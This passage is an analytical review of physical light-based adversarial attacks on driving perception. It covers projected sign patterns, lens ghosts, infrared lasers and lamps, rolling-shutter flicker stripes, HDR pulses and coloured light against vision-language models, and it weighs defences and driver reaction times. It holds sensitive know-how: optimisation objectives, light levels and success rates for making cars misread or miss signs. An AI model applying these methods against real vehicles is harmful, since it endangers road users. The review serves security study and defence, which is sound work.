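The researchers first had to find out which colours the projector could produce on the sign. They projected 27 plain colours in turn and filmed how the red and white parts of the sign looked under each. They took the median of ten frames to reduce camera noise, and left the projector dark between colours so that the camera could readjust.

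They then fitted a small neural network *P* to the measurements:

minimise over θ: Σ | P(s, p) − o |

Here *s* is the colour of the surface, *p* is the projected colour, *o* is the colour the camera recorded, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The predictions were off by less than 1% per colour channel. This approach needs no separate values for the sign's material, the projector's strength or the camera's exposure, because the recorded colours already include their effects. But the fit holds only for the lighting during the measurements.

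Projected light produced mostly shades of red on the red paint and bluish tones on the white. A printed sticker offers a much wider range, since it can be black or white anywhere on the sign.

### Computing the pattern

The program next searches for the projected image δ that makes the network least likely to report a stop sign. In simplified form, it solves

minimise over δ: E[ stop-sign score of t(P(x, δ)) ] + λ × visible change + roughness

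The score for an object detector is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all the boxes it reports. For a classifier that receives an image already cropped to the sign, the score is the probability of the stop-sign label. *E* is an average over random conditions *t*, as in expectation over transformation. These conditions include the background, brightness, viewing angle and sign size.

The roughness term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring parts of the pattern, which the camera would blur. The pattern is a coarse grid of 25 by 25 cells, so one image can work at several distances. Because *P* is a neural network, the program can calculate how each cell affects the score and adjust all the cells together. This white-box search took less than ten minutes for one of the detectors.

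### Why the attack fades in brighter surroundings

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two sign classifiers, Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, both from Eykholt and colleagues' work on stickers. They filmed a real stop sign indoors from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. The table shows the share of frames in which each network missed the sign.

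| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The paper's results on defences start from somewhat higher rates for the two classifiers, such as 12.79% instead of 7.2% for Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux. The reason for the difference is unclear, but both sets of figures show the same decline.

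The image-formation equation explains the trend. The projector added about 800 lux of white light to the sign. In ambient light of 120 lux, the brightest parts of the pattern received (120 + 800) / 120, or 7.7 times as much light as the unlit parts. At 600 lux, the ratio was only 2.3, which left the program far fewer colours to choose from.

However, some networks resisted the projection better than others. As the light increased from 180 to 300 lux, the attack's success rate against Mask R-CNN fell from 91% to 14%, while Lisa-CNN still missed every sign. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern on the face of the sign leaves intact. But it took about 300 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3, so a car maker could not simply replace YOLOv3 with it. Lisa-CNN was the weakest network even without the projection, and missed a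 few signs then too.

The researchers conclude that the attack is feasible below about 400 lux, such as near sunrise or sunset or on a dark, overcast day. They calculate that even a powerful projector would have to be within about 13 metres of the sign.

### The road test and the value of one good frame

For the outdoor test, the researchers drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h on a private road shortly before sunset, with about 120 lux on the sign. A phone in the car filmed the sign from 18 metres away until it left the picture at about 7 metres. They reused the indoor patterns without new measurements. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames.

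The detectors' result is more relevant to driving, because a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. In this test, the researchers marked the sign's position for the classifiers by hand. The networks also played no part in driving the car.

A miss rate of 77% may not be enough to hide a sign from a real car. At 15 km/h, the car covers the 11 metres in 2.6 seconds. A camera taking 20 frames a second would record about 53 frames in that time, and the detector would find the sign in roughly 12 of them.

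Those few detections could defeat the attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands and found that commercial sign readers commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that shows a false sign needs to succeed only once. When the researchers accounted for this memory, the success rates of some earlier attacks dropped from 50–90% to 6.6% or less.

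Wang and colleagues also used printed patches to try to hide real signs from the four cars. The patches had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, but worked every time in the other two. The researchers did not test projections, so it is still unknown how often SLAP would hide a sign from a commercial car.

### Patterns for one network and their effect on another

Patterns computed for one detector often worked on the other. At 120 lux, those designed for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and those designed for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. Neither set worked on Gtsrb-CNN in any frame at that light level, but at 440 lux each set made it miss the sign in about 40% of frames.

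The researchers also submitted frames to Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose internal workings they did not know. They counted only frames taken within six metres, because the service missed most of the more distant signs even without an attack. At 120 lux, it missed the sign in every frame, whichever detector the pattern came from. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 16% to 24% of frames, depending on the pattern.

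### Three defences and an untested comeback

Lovisotto and colleagues tried three defences on the two classifiers. One of them, SentiNet, looks for the part of an image that most influences the classifier's output and pastes it onto other images. If the pasted part changes their labels too, it is probably an adversarial sticker. The projected patterns cover the whole sign instead of a small part, and they escaped detection in 93% to 100% of the frames tested.

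Input randomisation resizes and shifts each image at random before classification. It gave almost no protection, because the patterns are already designed to withstand such changes. In brighter light, it increased misses by reducing the classifier's general accuracy. At 600 lux, it raised Gtsrb-CNN's miss rate from 12.79% to 51.37%.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, seemed to work much better. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 20.23% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 100% to 0.06% for Lisa-CNN. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than half a percentage point.

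But this test used patterns computed for the original networks. The researchers also retrained a copy of Lisa-CNN from scratch without any attacked images, and the projections fooled it in 0.0% of frames at 120 lux, according to the paper's appendix. Most of the protection may therefore come from replacing the network the attacker had studied. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

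In *Adversarial Color Projection*, Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) retrained a classifier on 1.35 million images tinted with coloured light, then ran their attack against the retrained network, using only digital images. The attack's success rate fell only from 97.6% to 78.2%, so adversarial training may offer much less protection once the attacker adapts.

Their attack is also much simpler than SLAP. The attacker shines a single colour and finds a colour, position and intensity that work by trial and error, using only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. Outdoors, the attack changed the classifier's answer for a street sign in 82.14% of 112 photographs. However, the target was a general image classifier with 1,000 everyday categories, and any answer other than "street sign" counted as a success, so the result is little help in judging whether a car would misread a speed limit. Gnanasambandam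 and colleagues' projection caused a more specific error, in which a stop sign was classified as a particular speed limit sign.

### GhostImage and reflections inside the lens

In GhostImage, an attack by Man and colleagues, the attacker shines a projector at the camera from one side rather than at the sign. A small part of the light bounces between the pieces of glass in the lens and forms faint shapes in the image, known as ghosts. An ordinary lamp produces a ghost of one colour, but a projector can produce one that contains a whole picture. GhostImage is an attack on the sensor, so a second camera outside the narrow beam would record an ordinary scene.

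The attacker can predict where the ghost will appear:

G = O − (A − O) / r

*O* is the centre of the image, *A* is the position of the light source in the image, *G* is the position of the ghost, and *r* is a constant for that ghost. The ghost can therefore cover the sign while the projector is well to the side, even outside the picture.

The main limit is how much detail the ghost can show. Only the few projector pixels whose light enters the lens form the ghost, and their number falls with the square of the distance. Man and colleagues used patterns of 32 by 32 cells at one metre and 2 by 2 at five metres. By their formula, about 6 by 6 cells should still be possible at five metres, so they may have tested coarser patterns than necessary.

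When researchers simply shrank pictures of other signs to fit the ghost, the classifier identified the real sign as the false one in 33% of trials at one metre and in none at five metres. Patterns computed with knowledge of the classifier had success rates of up to 100% at short distances.

In an outdoor test, the researchers put the camera on the bonnet of a vehicle at a junction and the projector on the kerb about four metres away. The table gives the success rate for changing the sign's label to a chosen one.

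| Time | Ambient light | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 lux | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 lux | 51% |
| Night | 30 lux | 42.9% |

Some changes, including turning a stop sign into a yield sign, worked every time at dusk and at night. GhostImage still worked in light almost seven times as bright as the 600 lux at which SLAP mostly failed. GhostImage shines light straight into the lens, whereas SLAP depends on the small share of its light that a sign reflects towards the camera.

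The experiments did not include a moving car, which would be a harder target. The attacker would have to keep the beam on the lens and the ghost over the sign. Man and colleagues acknowledge that without accurate tracking, the ghosts would appear only occasionally.

The same optical effect can also be used to detect the attack. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes checking whether a ghost overlaps a detected object, then using consistency over space and time to remove false alarms. The worst equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at one setting the check missed 5% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. The check would not detect SLAP, because SLAP creates no ghost over the sign.

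### A pattern on the curved body of a car

A stop sign is flat, but a car's bodywork bends a projected pattern differently from each viewpoint. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, added this distortion to a colour model much like SLAP's. They projected a checkerboard onto a car, marked where its corners landed, and fitted a thin-plate spline, a formula that bends a flat image smoothly until chosen points reach their measured positions:

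new position = f(x, y) + Σ wᵢ × rᵢ² × log(rᵢ)

The function *f* shifts, stretches and tilts the whole image. Each *rᵢ* is the distance from (x, y) to one marked corner, and the weight *wᵢ* sets how strongly that corner bends the image around it. The program then optimised the pattern so that a detector would no longer report a car.

The "car" was a one-tenth-scale remote-control model in a lecture room. At 100 lux, YOLOv3 missed it in 100% of frames taken from 1.5 to 2 metres away and within 7.5 degrees of straight behind it. That best case is much higher than the average over all tested angles at 1.5 metres:

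| Ambient light | YOLOv3, attack | YOLOv3, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 59% | 0% | 46% | 26% |
| 200 lux | 31% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% | 0% | 18% | 25% |

Mask R-CNN often failed to recognise the model car even without an attack. The projection added 20 percentage points to its miss rate at 100 lux but only 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, the detector missed the car less often with the projection than without it.

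Zhou and colleagues equate their distances of 1.5 to 2.5 metres with 15 to 25 metres on a road. This is reasonable for the car's apparent size to the camera, but not for the amount of light needed. A full-size car has 100 times the surface area of the model, so lighting the same share of it equally brightly would take 100 times as much light. The researchers also found the method suitable only for objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector, such as parked cars and traffic cones.

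### How far a projection moved an object in a depth map

The December 2025 attack by Kusakabe and colleagues on single-camera depth estimation, which chose its patterns by photographing real projections, aims to make an object seem to merge with the wall behind it. The researchers measured the result with a presence rate:

e = average of | estimated depth − wall depth | / | original depth − wall depth |

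The rate is an average over all the pixels in the attacked region. A rate of 1 means the object is fully present in the depth map, and 0 means it has vanished into the background. For Depth Anything v2, a recent depth network, the rate fell to 0.312 for a model locker. On average, the locker lost about 69% of its apparent distance from the wall, although its edges stayed visible.

The paper does not report an error in metres, and readers cannot calculate one from the presence rate because the paper does not state how far the locker stood from the wall. The tests used a one-twelfth-scale room with furniture, so they do not show how far away a projection could make a car or pedestrian appear.

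*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an average depth error of 18 metres on a target car when a patch, rather than projected light, covered a ninth of it. A patch can also darken a surface, which projected light cannot do, so this figure can't be used to estimate the error that light could cause.

### Coloured light and vision-language models

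Vision-language models connect images with text, so they can label or describe a picture or answer questions about it. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked such models with a single triangle of coloured light. They used a genetic algorithm to choose the triangle's position, size, shape and colour, aiming to lower the model's confidence in the right label and spread its predictions over wrong ones.

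Most of the evidence comes from digitally altered images. The researchers added the triangle to 300 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. Four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, were 93% to 98% accurate without the triangle and 11% to 36% accurate with it. Another model, LLaVA-1.5, answers questions about images, and its score fell from 68% to 24%.

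These digital results may overstate the effect of real light. The triangle was a half-transparent patch of colour, which can darken the pixels beneath it, whereas a real beam can only brighten them.

For the physical test, the researchers shone a triangle of light on household objects and filmed them for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Some models misclassified a backpack as a vase or a computer mouse as a remote control. But OpenAI's version of CLIP, which had lost the most accuracy in the digital test, was among the more resistant models in the physical one. The digital ranking is therefore a poor guide to which models real light would fool.

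The study mentions self-driving cars as a reason for concern, but the researchers tested neither a driving system nor a set of driving scenes. It is unclear whether a model that misnames a backpack on a table would also misjudge a pedestrian on a road. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests driving vision-language models in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. However, it uses patches to hide a pedestrian at a crossing and to disturb steering on a highway, so it does not show how light would affect these models.

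### Distance, angle, darkness, motion and knowledge

The studies' success rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers varied different conditions and held others fixed.

| Study | Distance | Angle | Ambient light | Motion | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | 1–12 m indoors, 7–18 m on a road | Up to 30° either side | 120–600 lux | Camera in a car at 10–15 km/h | White-box, plus tests on other models |
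| Man and colleagues | 1–5 m from projector to camera | Set by the position of the ghost | 30–40,000 lux outdoors | None | Camera known; classifier known or unknown |
| Hu and colleagues | Not given | Several | Not given | None | Labels and confidence scores |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.5–2.5 m at one-tenth scale | Up to 20° either side | 100–500 lux | Camera on a slider | White-box |
| Kusakabe and colleagues | Fixed, one-twelfth scale | Fixed | Not varied | None | Depth maps only |
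| Zhao, Hu and colleagues | Not given | Fixed | Not varied | None | Label probabilities |

Darkness is the best-supported condition for a successful attack. Three groups measured ambient light, and each found that the attack weakened or failed in the brightest setting they tried. There is much less evidence about motion. Only Lovisotto and colleagues filmed from a moving car, at no more than 15 km/h, and their projector and sign were both stationary. None of the groups kept a pattern aligned with a moving vehicle or a moving lens.

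Even attacks that need no knowledge of a model's internals require a good deal of access to its outputs. Kusakabe and colleagues' program received a new depth map after each of tens of thousands of photographs, and Hu and colleagues' search used the classifier's confidence scores. A person standing beside a road cannot normally read either from a passing car. An attacker there would have to prepare the pattern on another copy of the system or on a similar model, and SLAP's results show that a pattern prepared this way may work almost perfectly or not at all.

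## Can an attack use light that a human driver does not notice?

A driver who looked at the stop sign in Lovisotto and colleagues' experiment would have seen the coloured pattern on it, but other attacks are harder to notice. Split-second phantoms are brief, and bright strips of sunlight look ordinary. Some attacks use light that the eye cannot see, or that flickers too fast for it to follow.

Attacks that use light a human driver does not notice exploit three differences between cameras and eyes. Many image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which is invisible to people. Most sensors expose an image row by row, so a fast flicker can leave stripes across it. Many cameras also merge several exposures into one picture, and the merged picture can contain errors if the light changes between exposures.

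### Infrared light and the missing filter

People cannot see light with wavelengths longer than about 760 nanometres, but typical camera sensors respond to near-infrared light up to about 1,000 nanometres, as Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*. A sensor separates colours with a red, green or blue filter over each pixel. These filters let some infrared through, and the pixel records it as visible light. The infrared then appears in the picture as a false colour, usually purple or magenta.

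Most commercial cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but some car makers leave it out so that the camera works better at night. Manufacturers seldom say which cars lack it. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues write in *Invisible Reflections* that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3 is one car without the filter.

The study was presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2024, and some of its researchers had also worked on the dirty road patch. They aimed an infrared laser at a traffic sign from up to 25 metres away. A laser beam stays narrow over such distances, so the spot was compact, covering 7% to 17% of the sign in the outdoor tests. A program chose the spot's size and position using only a sign-recognition model's predictions and confidence scores.

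The attack worked in up to 100% of indoor tests with a still camera, and in at least 80.5% of outdoor tests with a vehicle moving at up to 13 km/h. Any wrong label counted as a success. Unlike with GhostImage, the attacker does not have to keep a beam on the moving car's camera, because the light reflects off the sign.

### Making a sign look like a particular other sign

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, wanted to choose the wrong label. They covered the whole sign with a pattern of lit and unlit squares by shining an infrared lamp through a printed film. For each colour channel, they model the lit areas as

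recorded value = ordinary value + ρ × ordinary red value

The factor ρ is largest in the red channel and shrinks as the ambient light gets brighter. The formula implies that infrared strongly changes the red and white parts of a sign but barely changes black digits, because black has a low red value. The lamp can only add light, as with a projector.

The search starts with randomly placed squares, moves some of them at random, and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to the chosen label. It averages over changes in angle, distance, brightness and blur, as in expectation over transformation. The table shows the success rates on real signs.

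| Intended error | Still camera, indoors | Still camera, outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

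The figures for still cameras come from only ten patterns per row, so 90% means nine of the ten worked. The moving-car figures are percentages of video frames. In the hiding attack, the detector still found the sign in 14% to 20% of these frames, which might be enough for a commercial system that stores its detections to register the sign. Zimmer and colleagues tested only openly available models, so their results do not show how a commercial car would respond.

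The abstract describes the lighting as bright, but the tests took place at about 1,000 lux, a tenth of ordinary daylight without direct sun. In digital simulations, the success rate for getting a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign fell from 76% at 10 lux to 15% at 4,000 lux. An attack with invisible light therefore still needs dim surroundings. Headlights had no significant effect at distances of 4 to 9 metres, partly because European rules limit how much light they may cast at the height of a sign.

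Kühr and colleagues used a spinning row of infrared lights in front of the sign instead. At high speed, the lights trace out a disc or a set of wedges, and an attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and off for the next. To record the whole pattern, the camera's exposure must last at least one full turn:

exposure time ≥ 1 / turns per second

If the fan turns 30 times a second, the camera's exposure would have to last 33 milliseconds to capture a full turn. A daylight exposure of one millisecond would capture only about a thirtieth of a turn, which is why the researchers describe an attack for dusk or night. They report high success rates on two signs and 12 recognition models at distances of up to 20 metres. A driver cannot see the infrared pattern but might notice the fan mounted on the road sign.

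### What an infrared filter costs

A filter that blocks infrared would remove these patterns before they reached the sensor. Kühr and colleagues evaluated such filters as a defence. Zimmer and colleagues agree that a filter would hide their pattern completely, but they reject it as a general solution because it would add cost and make the camera worse at night, including at finding lane markings. They cite earlier literature for the loss of night vision and did not measure it themselves.

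The objection is serious because the attacks also work best in dim light, so a camera that moved its filter aside after dark would be unprotected when the attacks are most effective. Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the signs, but it made them much harder to recognise in ordinary light.

Software can look for traces of the attack instead. Sato and colleagues built a detector based on the physical features of laser reflections. It caught 96% of the laser attacks and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of normal cases. An infrared lamp does not produce the strong grainy speckle of laser light, so Zimmer and colleagues tested for their own attack by counting the separate shapes in the image of a sign. Their pattern adds many small shapes.

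With a stationary camera, the shape count reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% without rejecting any ordinary sign. From a moving car, 25.3% of the attacked images got past the test, which also rejected about 3% of the ordinary ones. The researchers set the limit at 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving car, and chose both limits using the same images they tested on. A car would need one rule that worked at every distance, so its results would probably be worse.

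### Infrared lane lines

An infrared line on the road would more closely match the slanting false line in the 3.6-metre lane. *Weaponizing Infrared Against Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ju, Woo and colleagues, 2025), a two-page poster paper, presents early results from extending real lane lines, including across other lines, and from adding a single false line between two real ones.

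The lane detector LaneNet detected the false lines as real on simulated roads, and both LaneNet and LaneATT did so on miniature tracks with real infrared light. The paper gives no success rates or light levels, and tests on real vehicles were still planned. LaneATT's failure is not surprising, since drawn lines easily misled it in Sato and Chen's comparison.

The simulation tests whether a detector accepts an extra line, which earlier work had already shown can happen. Only the miniature tracks test infrared itself, and they leave out the hardest part, getting enough light back from full-size asphalt to a camera many metres away.

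### How flicker becomes coloured stripes

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of the image slightly later than the row above it. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a camera that starts a new row every 30 microseconds. They planned their road tests around an exposure of one millisecond per row.

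Suppose a lamp shines red for three milliseconds, then blue for three, and repeats. A hundred rows start their exposure during each colour:

| Rows, counted from 0 | Light during the exposure | Result in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0–66 | Red only | Red stripe |
| 67–99 | Red, then blue | Gradual change to blue |
| 100–166 | Blue only | Blue stripe |
| 167–199 | Blue, then red | Gradual change to red |

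The lamp repeats its colours 167 times a second. People stop seeing flicker at about 50 to 90 cycles a second, so a person would see a steady purple light. A suitable mixture of red, green and blue flashes would look white.

The stripes depend on a short exposure. If each row collected light for four milliseconds, it would receive at least one millisecond of each colour, and the stripes would fade into similar shades of purple.

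### Keeping the stripes on a moving sign

A sign grows in the picture as the car approaches. With this camera, a sign 75 centimetres tall covers about 150 rows at 20 metres and 300 at 10 metres. The camera starts exposing those rows one after another, over 4.5 milliseconds at 20 metres and 9 at 10 metres, so a flicker at a fixed rate would put twice as many stripes on the nearer sign. The stripes also drift up or down unless the flicker is synchronised with the camera's frames.

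Guo and colleagues built the GhostStripe attack to deal with both problems. It lights the sign with coloured lamps, tracks the approaching car and stretches the flicker to match the sign's size in the image. The first version keeps the stripes still but cannot control their height on the sign, so the attacker cannot predict which wrong label the car will give the sign. The second version lets the attacker choose the label, but someone with access to the car would have to install a sensor on its camera wiring to detect when each frame begins.

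The researchers drove a car at about 10 km/h towards a stop sign on a real road, in partly cloudy daytime weather. An earlier flicker attack without the timing control caused a wrong label in 54.5% of frames, but the label kept changing. The first version of GhostStripe raised the rate to 81.5%, with the same wrong label in about half of all frames. The second version made the classifier label the sign as "priority road", which gives the driver right of way, in 83.2% of frames on average and 97% in the best run. The GhostStripe averages are for patterns computed with knowledge of the classifier's internals. Without that knowledge, the averages were 73.4% for the first version and 82.4% for the second.

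Speeds of up to 30 km/h made no clear difference, but the shape of the sign did matter, at least in a stationary test. The first version of the attack made the classifier misread a yield sign in 54.8% of cases when the attacker knew the classifier's internals, and in none when the attacker did not.

GhostStripe is unusual among attacks that use reflected light, both for its daytime results and because darkness can work against it. In laboratory tests of the second version, exposures of 1/750 of a second or less gave high success rates at every distance. At 1/250 of a second, the classifier never returned the chosen label. Because cameras often lengthen their exposure in dim light, the attacker needs enough daylight to keep the exposure short, but not so much that it overpowers the lamps.

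Guo and colleagues argue that cars need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second anyway, to avoid motion blur. They used their own classifier, and no driving system acted on its labels. They also did not study whether people would find the lit sign suspicious.

They suggested two changes to the camera but tested neither. One is a global shutter, which exposes every row at once, so flicker would tint or brighten the whole picture evenly instead of leaving stripes. The other is to expose the rows in a random order, which would scatter the stripes. Both would add cost and require new hardware.

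### When a camera merges exposures

A short exposure keeps detail in bright areas such as headlights and sky, while a long one records dark areas. High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras combine short and long exposures, often taken one after another. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupt this process with a pulsed lamp.

In one common method, the software divides each recorded value *I* by its exposure time *t* and takes a weighted average:

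estimated brightness = Σ (w × I / t) / Σ w

Suppose a dark patch of road gives 2 units of light per millisecond. Exposures of 1, 6 and 50 milliseconds record 2, 12 and 100 units, and dividing each amount by its exposure time gives the same estimate of 2. If pulses add 300 units to the longest exposure only, its estimate rises to 400 / 50 = 8, and the equally weighted average of the three estimates rises from 2 to 4.

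Extra light can make the final picture darker. The last processing step may dim the whole image because the scene seems brighter than it is. Or the pulses may push the long exposure to its upper limit, so the software discards it and is left with short exposures that contain little detail from the dark areas.

This attack is the easiest to notice of those in this section. The pulses are too fast to see, but a person in front of the lamp would see a bright light pointed at the car.

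### Eight cameras and a parked car

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors, with the lamp two metres away in low light. They compared the pulses with a steady lamp and with flashes at random frequencies. For each comparison, the table shows the share of frames that were at least 50% darker under the pulses.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
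| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 19.7% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

The HQ Camera's results weaken the explanation, because it darkened more often than the Camera Module 3 even though it was not merging exposures. The researchers acknowledge that strong pulses can also disturb cameras without HDR, but point out that the most extreme darkening, of 80% or more, was much more common on the iPhone and the Wyze camera.

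The percentages also depend on which baseline is used. The Wyze camera's median brightness value was 68.2 under steady light, 9.0 under the pulses, and 11.2 with no lamp. The pulses mostly cancelled the lamp's own light and made the original dark scene slightly darker. Even so, the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as if visibility were poor, in all ten trials with pulses and in none of the 20 comparison trials.

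The eighth camera was a comma 3X running openpilot in a parked car outdoors, with the lamp three metres in front of it. Openpilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red, blocked path when an object was present, but it displayed neither under the pulses. In 23% of the analysed frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the lamp. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, amid glare.

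This test did not compare the pulsed light with a steady light, so ordinary glare might also have made the path disappear. Some images contained a dark horizontal band, which a rolling shutter can produce under pulsed light even without HDR. The car never moved, and the researchers do not claim that object detection, planning or steering failed.

The effect also depends heavily on darkness and distance. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60 units in complete darkness to about 6 at 27 lux. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. In simulated daytime, it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings.

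### Rejecting the odd exposure

A camera could check its exposures against one another before merging them. Domeke and colleagues tested this in their own image-processing software on simulated night scenes with three exposures each. The check compared the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference and left out any that differed too much. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

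This was an easy version of the problem, because the researchers corrupted only the longest of the three exposures. A real change in lighting, such as an oncoming car's headlights, could also make the check reject a useful exposure. The unoptimised program added about 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes 20 frames a second.

The researchers also suggest making small random changes to the timing of the exposures, so that regular pulses would not keep hitting the same exposure. They did not test this, and it could disrupt software that expects frames at fixed intervals. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same time, which reduces the gap between exposures that the attack exploits. Domeke and colleagues do not expect the attack to carry over directly to these sensors, but they did not test any.

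## When does a wrong detection become a wrong manoeuvre?

Many of the success rates reported for signs and lamps are calculated per camera frame. A car leaves its lane only if the error lasts long enough to pass through the tracking, planning and steering software and the driver does not correct it in time.

### How long a car takes to leave its lane

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the middle of the 3.6-metre lane, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it points 3 degrees away from the direction of the lane and nothing corrects it, then

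time to reach the line = spare width / (speed × sin(heading error))

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car moves sideways at about 1.05 metres per second and reaches the line in 0.86 seconds. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it takes 1.7 seconds. The car covers about 17 metres of road in both cases, so driving more slowly gives the driver more time but does not force the attacker to make a longer line.

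The slanting false line could cause an error of this size. If it replaces the left-hand boundary at an angle of 6 degrees and the detector still finds the right-hand line, the path midway between them slants by about 3 degrees.

The calculation leaves out the time the car takes to turn from pointing straight ahead. Turning by 3 degrees and straightening the wheels again takes at least 1.0 second at the higher speed and 1.4 seconds at the lower one. The car already drifts sideways during the turn, so the turn adds only half of that time to the total. These times assume that Sato and colleagues' limit of 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds applies to the steering wheel, that the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of steering, and that the axles are 2.7 metres apart.

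| Starting condition | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Car already points 3 degrees off | 0.86 s | 1.7 s |
| Car starts straight and turns as fast as it can | 1.35 s | 2.4 s |

A camera that takes 20 frames a second records about 17 frames in 0.86 seconds. If a false line misled the detector in 90% of frames, and each frame were independent of the others, the detector would be wrong in all 17 frames only 17% of the time. But neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to come in longer runs. Software that carries lane positions forward from one frame to the next may also keep a false line through a correct frame or two. The same success rate per frame can therefore make one car drift steadily and another wobble only briefly.

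### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

Sato and colleagues counted a road patch as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, and later lane studies adopted the same limit. Sato's team took the limit from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds on average to recognise a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to respond. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. The team chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating their attack.

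Road engineers design for a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which is longer than 90% of drivers need, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts*. Normal reaction times range from about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, and the guide uses 1.1 seconds for the average driver.

Corada's *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* traces the design value partly to a study of 321 drivers by Johansson and Rumar. Drivers who expected to brake took 0.66 seconds on average, and those who did not expect it took about a second longer. In later field studies of more than 50 drivers and 3,000 braking manoeuvres, summarised by the US National Academies, the 90th-percentile time was 2.5 seconds.

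Assuming a long reaction time is cautious in road design, because it leads to longer sight lines, but not in an attack study, because it gives the attack more time to succeed. All four times in the table are shorter than 2.5 seconds, but only one, 0.86 seconds, is shorter than the mean driver's reaction time of 1.1 seconds.

Even a driver who reacts in time may not keep the car in its lane. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) count reaction time only up to the start of the manoeuvre, such as the first touch of the brake pedal. The car keeps drifting after that until the driver's steering takes effect.

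These reaction times are also for people braking in cars they are driving themselves. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that someone supervising automated steering is in a similar position to a driver who may suddenly have to brake. They expect the person supervising to react more slowly, and cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel may therefore react within the 2.5-second limit, while an inattentive one may need longer.

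Their main result does not depend on the exact limit, because the full patch pushed the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds. The limit matters more for weaker attacks. When the researchers covered only six of the patch's 15 sections, the success rate fell to 76.3% and the average time rose to 1.63 seconds, which would leave an average driver about half a second to steer back.

### Measuring lane errors in metres

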